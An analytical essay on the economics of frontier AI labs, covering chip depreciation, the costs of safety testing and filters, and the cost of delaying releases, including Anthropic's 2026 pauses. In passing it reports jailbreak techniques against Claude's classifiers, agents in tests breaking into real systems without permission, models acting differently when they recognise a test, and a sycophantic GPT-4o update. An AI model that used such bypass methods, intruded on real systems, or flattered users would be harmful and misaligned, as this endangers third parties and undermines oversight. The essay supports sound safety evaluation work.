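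Most chips still work after three years. The dispute is about how long they can earn more than they cost to run. Suppose a new chip rents for $4 an hour and produces ten times as many tokens as an old one. Customers who can get the new chip will pay at most 40 cents an hour for the old one. If power and space cost 30 cents an hour, the old chip earns its owner 10 cents an hour, and the next generation will probably make it worthless. If the new chip is only three times as productive, the old one can rent for up to $1.33 an hour and may run profitably for years.

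The evidence on how long AI chips stay useful is mixed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation, which suggests that older chips become outdated quickly. Yet the rent for an H100, a chip from that previous generation, rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Chips were in short supply then, so the increase is weak evidence of what old chips will earn once supply catches up.

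A cloud contract does not fully protect a lab from the risk that its chips become outdated. If the contract fixes both the chips and the price for five years, the lab keeps paying for old chips while rivals rent better ones. A contract that only sets a minimum payment is safer if the lab can spend the money on newer chips as they arrive. A lab that owns its chips records their depreciation in its own accounts. As Anthropic buys more equipment, its reported profit will therefore depend more on its estimate of the equipment's useful life.

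### Airlines, power plants and steel mills

An AI lab cannot sell an idle hour on a chip later, just as an airline cannot sell an empty seat after take-off. Airlines also lease planes for years, while passengers book only weeks or months ahead. But a plane can fly for more than 20 years, and a new aircraft model typically burns only about 15 to 20% less fuel than the one it replaces, so an old plane can still compete.

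The comparison with power plants fits the cloud companies better than the labs. A power developer often signs long contracts with electricity buyers before building a plant, so the buyers carry much of the risk of weak demand. Cloud companies have done the same with labs. A lab is more like a company that buys energy under long contracts and resells it to customers who can switch suppliers.

American gas pipelines were in that position in the 1980s. They had signed take-or-pay contracts with gas producers at high prices, but then prices fell and their customers became free to buy cheaper gas elsewhere. Columbia Gas, one of the largest pipeline companies, filed for bankruptcy in 1991, largely because of such contracts. The labs' demand has been growing much faster than demand for gas ever did, but their contracts leave them open to the same problem.

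Anthropic looks like heavy industry when judged by the capital it uses, even though its own capital spending is tiny. A gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs roughly $40 billion to $50 billion, and Anthropic already had one to two gigawatts before October 2025. If it was using two gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, its business used about $1.18 to $1.47 of capital per dollar of yearly revenue, including capital owned by others. The invented steel mill needed $1.43, and real American carmakers need about 93 cents.

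Replacing a data centre's capital costs far more each year than replacing a steel plant's. Suppose a data centre costs $40 billion, of which $32 billion is equipment that lasts five years and $8 billion is buildings that last 25. Replacement costs average about $6.7 billion a year. For a steel plant that cost the same and lasted 25 years, they would average $1.6 billion a year.

Unlike companies in these industries, labs can move spare capacity from serving customers to training models or running experiments. Training a large model takes thousands of chips on a fast network, so spare chips scattered across several data centres are more useful for small experiments. Moving chips to research also doesn't cover a lab's payments to its suppliers. If the mostly committed lab in the example lost a fifth of its customers, it would have $1 billion of spare computing for research, but it would still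 lose $800 million that year unless this replaced research computing it was already paying for.

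## What safety work costs and what drives each cost

A lab pays for safety work in four ways. It employs safety researchers whether or not it releases anything, tests each new model, runs filters on each request, and loses sales for each day it holds back a finished model. Over any period, the total is

> safety bill = standing cost per year × years
>
> + cost per model × number of models
>
> + cost per request × number of requests
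>
> + cost per day of delay × days of delay

The standing cost covers research staff and security, such as protecting model files from thieves. The cost per model covers evaluations, red-teaming and safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and be honest with users. The cost per request covers safeguards and monitoring.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion a year and spends $3 billion serving its models. It employs 200 safety and security staff at $1 million each, including shares, and spends another $100 million on security equipment and computing for safety research. It releases five models a year. Safety testing and training cost $20 million per model, and the lab delays each release by ten days, which costs $2 million a day. Safeguards add 1% to its serving costs.

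| Part of the bill | Grows with | Yearly cost | If use doubles | If the number of models doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing costs | Time | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Costs per model | Models | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Costs per request | Use | $30 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Delay | Days of delay | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
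| Total | | $530 million | $560 million | $730 million |

Most safety costs don't depend on how much people use the models. If use and revenue both double, safety costs fall from 5.3% of revenue to 2.8%, assuming a day of delay still costs the same. If the lab instead releases twice as many models without earning more, they rise to 7.3%.

Safety costs are hard to separate from other costs because a lab with no interest in safety would still pay for some of the same work. Security keeps dangerous models away from criminals and trade secrets away from competitors. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

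### What a test costs to run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several labs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards turned off, both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed.

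The runs were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000.

Building the test cost far more than running it. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network. If five engineers worked on it at $200,000 a year each, their pay alone came to more than $400,000, or about 200 times the cost of the 12 runs. Two models now solve the test every time, much sooner than AISI's chief executive had expected. AISI will need a harder test to measure whether the next model is better at hacking.

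Prices for other large tests come mostly from academic benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many of these prices, including those from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks under similar conditions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median price of $163 for one run of the leaderboard's coding test.

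| Test | What the model has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require tools and web searches | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine benchmarks, with nine models | About $40,000 |

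These benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, but a hacking test uses models and computing in much the same way. The prices are also rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that a run with a published cost of $489.29 should have cost $41.76. The figures differed because the two calculations treated stored prompts differently.

A lab that tests its own model pays for chips rather than the retail price of tokens. At Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026, tokens that retail for $168 would cost about $25 to supply. Outside testers pay the retail price unless a lab gives them free access.

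### Why longer tasks cost more to test

The cost of running a test is

> tasks × attempts at each task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Because an agent processes its whole history at every step, the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Extending the 100-step task described earlier to 200 steps raises the total from about 5 million tokens to about 20 million. Even with discounts for stored text, a task twice as long can cost much more than twice as much.

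Testers also have to give the model enough tokens to keep working. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens in hacking tests as earlier limits allowed. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a similar trend, in which the largest token budget that still improves results grows over time. A tight limit can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in cost about $50, so testers who capped each run at $40 would probably have seen no break-ins.

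Agent tests are also harder to make cheaper by using fewer tasks. Researchers cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Hugging Face reports that multiple-choice and similar tests can often shrink 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order, while agent tests can shrink only 2- to 3.5-fold. Each agent task is long and its result depends partly on luck, so removing one loses more information.

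Tests also have to be repeated because an agent can pass or fail by luck. In one customer service test, agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Safety tests need even more repetition when the aim is to show that a model rarely does something. If a model behaves well in every run, testers can be 95% confident that

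> its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ number of runs

Twelve clean runs only show that the failure rate is probably below 25%. At $168 a run, ruling out a failure rate of 1% would take about 300 clean runs and cost about $50,000, while ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 and cost about $5 million. These figures assume the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, which is often doubtful.

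Some of this cost is avoidable. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether an agent will succeed and stops the run early once confidence in the prediction is high enough. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. Stopping runs early saves less when testing for rare failures, because a run that looks fine halfway through may still fail.

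### Specialists, vulnerabilities and secure test sites

Human red-teamers cost more per attempt than automated tests, but they find weaknesses that automated tests miss. When Anthropic developed its newer filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, outside red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Anthropic paid for results rather than time, but at an assumed $200 an hour, the work would have cost about $350,000.

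In safety testing, materials can cost more than people. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a client that wanted a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw reportedly costs $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted it, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it. One frontier lab suggested letting its model search the internet for new flaws instead, which would be cheaper but could put real systems at risk.

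Testers also need secure places to run dangerous models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission, and it has since strengthened its test environment. A lab pays to build such an environment once and then must maintain it, so most of the expense is a standing cost.

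A demanding set of tests is cheap by a frontier lab's standards. Suppose a lab pays for 30,000 long runs ($5 million), 20 software flaws ($2 million), a new simulated network ($400,000), 1,736 hours of red-teaming ($350,000) and eight rounds of the leaderboard ($320,000). The total is about $8 million, or 0.16% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research between o3 and GPT-5. This excludes the salaries of the staff who design the tests and interpret the results, as well as the cost of safety training, which labs do not separate from other training in their accounts.

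### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

Of all safety spending, safeguards most resemble a manufacturer's costs, because they use some computing on every request. In 2025, Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, small language models trained to spot harmful conversations using a written list of what is allowed. One classifier checked the user's messages and another checked Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* puts their computing cost at 23.7% of the cost of running the unguarded model. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's defences from 86% to 4.4%.

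Attackers still got through, some by hiding a harmful question in pieces across a long computer program and others by telling Claude to replace chemical names with harmless words. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that read the question and answer together. It worked better but cost 50% more than the pair it replaced.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation required in two steps. First, they used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only about 10% of it to a larger one. Next, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks the numbers Claude already computes while writing for signs of harm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

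The table compares the four systems. The third column is the relative cost multiplied by 23.7%, and the last counts serious weaknesses found per million red-teaming attempts.

| System | Cost relative to the older classifiers | Approximate addition to serving costs | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 23.7% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 36% | 8.9 |
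| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 6.6% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% overhead for the last system on Claude Opus 4 traffic, close to the 0.8% in the table. The evidence that this system is also the safest is weaker, because the counts are too small for a firm ranking. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in it, two in the single classifier and five in the two-stage version.

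The filters also refuse some harmless requests. The 2025 version refused an extra 0.38% of them, while the newer system refused 0.05% of all requests. If Anthropic lost an average sale with each refusal, it would have lost about $62 million in the first half of 2026 at the older rate and $8 million at the newer one. The real losses were probably smaller, since many customers would rephrase the request and try again.

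Research that makes a filter cheaper is a fixed cost, and the savings grow with use. Cutting the filters' overhead from 23.7% to 1% would save about $3 million a day on Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026, if the filters covered all its traffic. Even if all 29 people listed on the paper had worked on it full-time for a year at $1 million each, the savings would cover their pay in about ten days. A lab with a hundredth of the traffic would need almost three years to cover the same pay.

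The 1% covers protection against only a few kinds of weapons. Filters for hacking, fraud or agents that disobey instructions would cost extra, although they could share some of the same computing. Labs will also have to keep paying for new filters and more red-teaming because attackers keep improving. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had an automated method for bypassing the best-defended systems.

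### The same filter at two labs

A filter that adds a fixed percentage to serving costs uses a larger share of revenue at a lab with a low gross margin. The next table applies the percentage added by each version of Anthropic's classifiers to each lab's whole cost of revenue. The amounts are upper estimates, because cost of revenue includes expenses besides computing and may already include some filtering. OpenAI has its own system, which checks the topic first and uses a more expensive classifier only when necessary.

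| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue per dollar of revenue | 15 cents | 57 cents |
| Added by the 2025 classifiers | 3.5 cents | 13.6 cents |
| Added by the 2026 classifiers | 0.15 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Reported gross margin | 85% | 43% |
| Gross margin with the 2025 classifiers added | 82% | 29% |
| Gross margin with the 2026 classifiers added | 85% | 42% |

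The older filters would have cost OpenAI almost four times as much per dollar of revenue as Anthropic because the two companies' margins differed. In the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's gross margin was about 12%, a 23.7% overhead would have cost it about 21 cents per dollar of revenue, more than its entire gross profit. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the older system's computing cost and refusals made it harder to deploy.

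The comparison changes when a lab has no spare chips. If the filters have to run on chips that would otherwise serve customers, a 23.7% overhead means the lab can answer about 19% fewer requests. It then loses about 19 cents per dollar of revenue whatever its margin, while its computing bill stays the same. For Anthropic, that is more than five times the 3.5 cents in the table. A lab could avoid losing sales by taking chips from research, but that would leave fewer for its next model. With the 2026 filters, the loss is only about 1% even when chips are scarce.

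### How much labs spend on safety altogether

Anthropic and OpenAI do not list safety spending separately in their income statements, and Alphabet includes the costs of Google DeepMind, its subsidiary, in its own accounts. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of revenue, staff pay or computing any of these labs devotes to safety.

Independent estimates mostly count people or publications. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares the investment in their jobs to a rounding error. If the flight carried 400 people, each paid $1 million a year, their pay would total $400 million. That is about 2% of OpenAI's 2025 research and development expense, even though Olson was writing about more than one company. This estimate leaves out computing, filters and security,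 and it depends on who counts as a safety worker.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the safety share of what labs publish, using a language model to classify the titles of papers and posts. This share is a poor guide to spending, because a short post counts as much as a project that used thousands of chips. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep research on better models secret and to publicise their safety work. They are hard to compare with each other too, because Google DeepMind lists its papers in an index while OpenAI and Anthropic put selected work on their websites.

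### Two targets for safety spending

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month, to be used over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

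Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would soon have been much less than a fifth of the company's computing. If a lab's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. If OpenAI had promised to use 20% of each year's computing, the amount would have grown with the company.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed the second target in *Science* in May 2024, calling on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. No frontier lab has announced that it meets this target. A third of OpenAI's research and development expense was $6.4 billion in 2025, and a third of Anthropic's was $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

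Anthropic could have raised safety work to a third of its research spending by moving money from other research, which would have left its operating result unchanged but might have weakened its next models. If it had instead kept spending $9.7 billion on other research, it would have needed another $4.9 billion for safety work to make up a third of the total. Its operating loss for the half-year would have risen from $0.7 billion to about $5.5 billion. This assumes that none of the $9.7 billion already went to safety, so the extra amount needed was actually smaller.

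Testing alone could not use up that much money, since a third of OpenAI's 2025 research budget could have bought the $8 million set of tests about 800 times. A target of this size makes sense mainly for open-ended research, such as work on how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. That kind of research can use as much computing as research on better models.

### Is money the limit?

Anthropic could easily afford more tests. It has large cash reserves and, according to Mowshowitz, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Academic and non-profit testers have far less money. Hugging Face notes that one run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget. The Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI runs with partners, had raised £27 million by February 2026 and spread its first grants over 60 projects.

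Testers need time with a model and enough access to it, and both are hard to buy at any price. Several testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they run out of access before they finish testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, at most 96 hours. Its 12 runs would have taken about 185 hours one after another, so AISI must have run some of them at the same time, which a tester with a tightly limited connection could not have done.

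Labs could remove some of these limits without spending much. Lawrence Chan, a former employee of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that labs give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they are judging. He attributes short testing periods and limited access to that dependence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's listing documents commit it to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, which could give them more time and better access.

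Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, thinks outside testing should happen during training, because a model can do harm while a lab is still training it or testing it internally. This would give testers more time without delaying the release, but they would have to test several unfinished versions of each model. Repeating the $8 million set of tests on 20 versions would cost $160 million. A lab could save most of that by running cheap tests on every version and the full set only when the results changed sharply.

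Safety researchers inside a lab compete for chips with the teams that train and serve its models. One percent of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget would be about $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate, far more than any of the test prices above. When chips are scarce, a larger budget doesn't help a safety team unless managers also take chips from other teams.

Skilled people are scarce too, and hiring more of them does not speed up every task. A team that needs five months to build a realistic network can't build it in the two weeks before a release, even with ten times the money, so the lab has to pay for the network before it knows what the new model can do.

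## What it costs to slow down

Delaying a release usually costs a lab far more than testing the model. The demanding set of tests priced earlier costs about $8 million, while a six-week delay to an important new model can cost a lab of Anthropic's size hundreds of millions of dollars in profit.

A lab can slow down by postponing a model's training, holding back a finished model, or releasing a model to only some users. All three can let rivals move ahead, but they differ in what else the lab loses and what it gains.

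| | What the lab loses | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing training | Sales months later, if the finished model arrives late, and the use of chips reserved for the run | Time to improve security and training methods before a more capable model exists |
| Holding back a finished model | Extra sales from the first day, and the use of chips reserved for serving it | Time to test the actual model and strengthen its safeguards |
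| Limiting who may use it | Sales to the excluded customers | Some income and experience with real users, with fewer chances for misuse |

A lab can easily switch chips reserved for a large training run to smaller experiments or to serving customers. It can also use a finished model internally while holding it back from the public. This lowers the cost of delaying release, since the model can help with research, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the model will misbehave inside the company.

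### A formula for the cost of waiting

The net cost of a delay to the lab is

> extra gross profit per day × days of delay
>
> + cost of chips left idle
>
> + later profit lost to rivals
>
> − losses from incidents avoided
>
> − profit from a better product

Extra gross profit is what the lab earns with the new model on sale minus what it would earn without it. Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would add 10% to its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The added $1.7 billion would yield $1.445 billion of gross profit at the 85% margin the company reported for the first half of 2026. That is $15.7 million a day over the 92-day quarter, so holding the model back for six weeks costs about $660 million.

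The calculation counts only extra sales because the old models would keep selling during a delay. If the new model brought in $6.8 billion a quarter, but $5.1 billion of that came from customers who would otherwise have used older Claude models, Anthropic would lose only $1.7 billion in sales for each quarter it waited. Counting all of the new model's sales would put the cost of a six-week delay at $2.6 billion, four times the correct figure.

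Other assumptions change the answer too:

| Assumption | Cost of six weeks |
|---|---|
| Basic case | $660 million |
| Cloud partners keep 20% of what they sell | $590 million |
| Customers make half of the missed purchases later | $330 million |
| The chips reserved for the new model stand idle, and the lab still pays for them | $780 million |
| Those chips replace short-notice computing that costs 25% more | $630 million |
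| The model's successor also arrives six weeks late | $1.39 billion |

The basic case assumes that the lab avoids spending about $116 million to serve the sales it misses. Under a take-or-pay contract, it may owe that money anyway. But a lab that is short of chips, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, can use the chips freed by the missed sales to cut its most expensive rentals.

If the successor's release date is fixed, a six-week delay means the new model spends six fewer weeks as the lab's best product. The $660 million is the profit from those six weeks, so adding another sum for the model's shorter life would count the same loss twice. If the successor is also delayed by six weeks, the new model remains the lab's best product for as long as planned, but the lab waits for two improvements instead of one. If the successor would have added another tenth to sales, the second wait costs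 about $730 million.

Losing customers to rivals could cost more than any of these amounts. With quarterly sales of $17 billion, losing 2% of them for a year costs about $1.2 billion in gross profit, and losing 1.1% costs as much as the six-week delay. No one has published data on how many customers a lab loses for each week it waits, so any estimate of this loss is a guess.

The benefits are just as uncertain. If a serious incident would cost the lab $10 billion, six weeks of extra work would have to reduce its probability by 6.6 percentage points to justify the $660 million cost. If the extra time instead improved the model enough to add 12% to sales rather than 10%, the improvement would take about seven months to pay for the delay, which is longer than GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model. A lab that considers only its own profit will therefore often find a long delay hard to justify, even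 when the delay would prevent serious harm to other people.

### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, he announced what Anthropic had done in response in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which combined proposals for legislation with voluntary steps, including all three kinds of delay.

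Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay will be longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

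Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for those models. Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), adds that the company limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Some news reports confused the release pause, which has no fixed length, with the training delay, which was a separate decision. Models already on sale stayed available, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9.

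As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more powerful. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

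The formula gives a rough cost for these steps. At $1 million each, 100 people cost $100 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's research and development spending at its rate in the first half of 2026. The training delay costs more, but most of that cost comes later. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) reports revenue equivalent to $81 billion a year as of November. If the next model would add a tenth to that and arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses about $790 million in gross profit. The actual delay should be shorter. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the delay, though far from all of it.

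The 14-day wait costs less. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $740 million on research and development in two weeks. If the new model would have made all that work 10% more productive, each wait costs it about $74 million in research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these steps would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Waiting periods do more, if labs keep applying them as AI speeds up AI research:

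| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The training delay has a smaller effect because it happens once and other research continues in the meantime, while a waiting period slows every round of improvement.

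Anthropic mainly wanted the six-week delay to make its next model harder to steal and less likely to deceive its users. Achieving that could make the delay worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the delay will have that effect.

It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. Outside evaluators such as METR, who now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, could check by comparing the original training schedule with the revised one.

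Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence that delay costs a company little, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend. In October, Mowshowitz had read the company's listing documents as saying that it would slow down only with the rest of the industry, but it then briefly slowed down alone. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs pacing that outsiders can predict and verify rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

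### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Comparing delayed models with those released on time can mislead, because labs choose when to delay and may be more willing to wait when they expect a model to sell poorly. In June 2026, the US government forced a delay on Anthropic for reasons unrelated to sales, which makes the episode a kind of natural experiment.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models remained available. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Officials lifted the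 restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly despite the 19-day withdrawal of its best model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts its annualized revenue at $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion by the end of July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, covers the second quarter, which contains almost all of the withdrawal.

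These figures can't show what the withdrawal cost. If Fable 5 would have added a tenth to second-quarter sales, 19 days without it reduced revenue by about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's total. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion that quarter, which would hide a loss of this size.

The timing also makes the episode a poor guide to other delays. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. A withdrawal after six months would disrupt far more work. Chips were also scarce at the time, and Anthropic could use the ones reserved for Fable 5 to serve its older models.

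The withdrawal may have cost Anthropic more by shortening its lead over competitors than through lost sales in June. On July 12, 33 days after Fable 5's launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly in the same class. Fable 5 had been withdrawn for 19 of those days. Because Anthropic was short of computing power, it had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by usage. It kept postponing the change, and on July 18 it announced that its more expensive plans would include Fable 5 permanently. Willison (2026) attributed the reversal mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. With 19 more days as the clear leader, Anthropic might have sold more of Fable 5 at the higher usage price, although OpenAI would still have released GPT-5.6 Sol.

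Revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but this is not good evidence of lasting damage. Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including customers' dislike of some Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's models, Fable's rules on keeping customer data, and a seasonal dip in use.

In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the June order as a risk to its reputation and warns that similar orders could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning of "material revenue losses" refers to different events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

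Weekly sales to individual customers would be much more informative. An analyst could compare customers who had switched to Fable 5 by June 12 with similar customers who had not, and see whether the first group spent less during the withdrawal or left afterwards. Anthropic has these records but publishes revenue only for whole quarters.

### Less time for testing

If a day of delay costs $15.7 million, cutting testing from six weeks to one saves a lab about $550 million. That gives labs a strong incentive to hurry, and the best evidence that they respond to it comes from OpenAI.

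OpenAI said it spent six months testing and improving the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of its successor, GPT-4o, into one week. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

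The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

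That reply has some merit, since twelve runs of a hacking test take little longer than one if testers can run them all at once. The reported periods also don't show that OpenAI cut testing by a factor of 25, because GPT-4's six months included work to make the model safer, while the figure for o3 is how long some testers had access. But even with automated tests, people need time before launch to think of new attacks and investigate strange results.

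A lab can sometimes do more testing without more delay. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Governments, outside companies and its own staff then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past them.

### Fixing a model after release

A lab has less reason to wait if it can fix problems cheaply after release. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang studied this trade-off for ordinary software, using a mathematical model rather than data from actual releases.

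In the model, a company can keep testing and release a program with fewer bugs, or release it sooner and pay for patches. Bugs reduce what customers will pay, but waiting loses sales. Creating a patch costs about the same however many customers install it. A $1 million patch costs $100 per customer if there are 10,000 customers, but 10 cents per customer if there are 10 million. A carmaker, by contrast, has to repair every car it recalls.

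A software company with a large market therefore has more reason to release early and invest in patching. The two choices reinforce each other because a company that patches well loses less by shipping bugs. When Arora and colleagues added a competitor to their model, the company whose product was worth more to customers released even earlier than a monopolist would.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded to the Amazon report by spending about two weeks training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Because Anthropic runs the model on chips it controls, one fix protected every user at once. Two weeks of extra testing before the launch would have cost about $220 million at $15.7 million a day, and might not have found the problem.

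But the patch's new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 hands blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A lab can therefore keep losing sales and paying more for filtering as use of a patched model grows, unlike a software company whose patched program works as well as before.

A lab can also recall a model that runs only on its own or its partners' servers. On the day it received the order, Anthropic announced that it was removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. A lab cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, or weights that someone has stolen. This is one reason to improve security before training, as Anthropic says it is doing.

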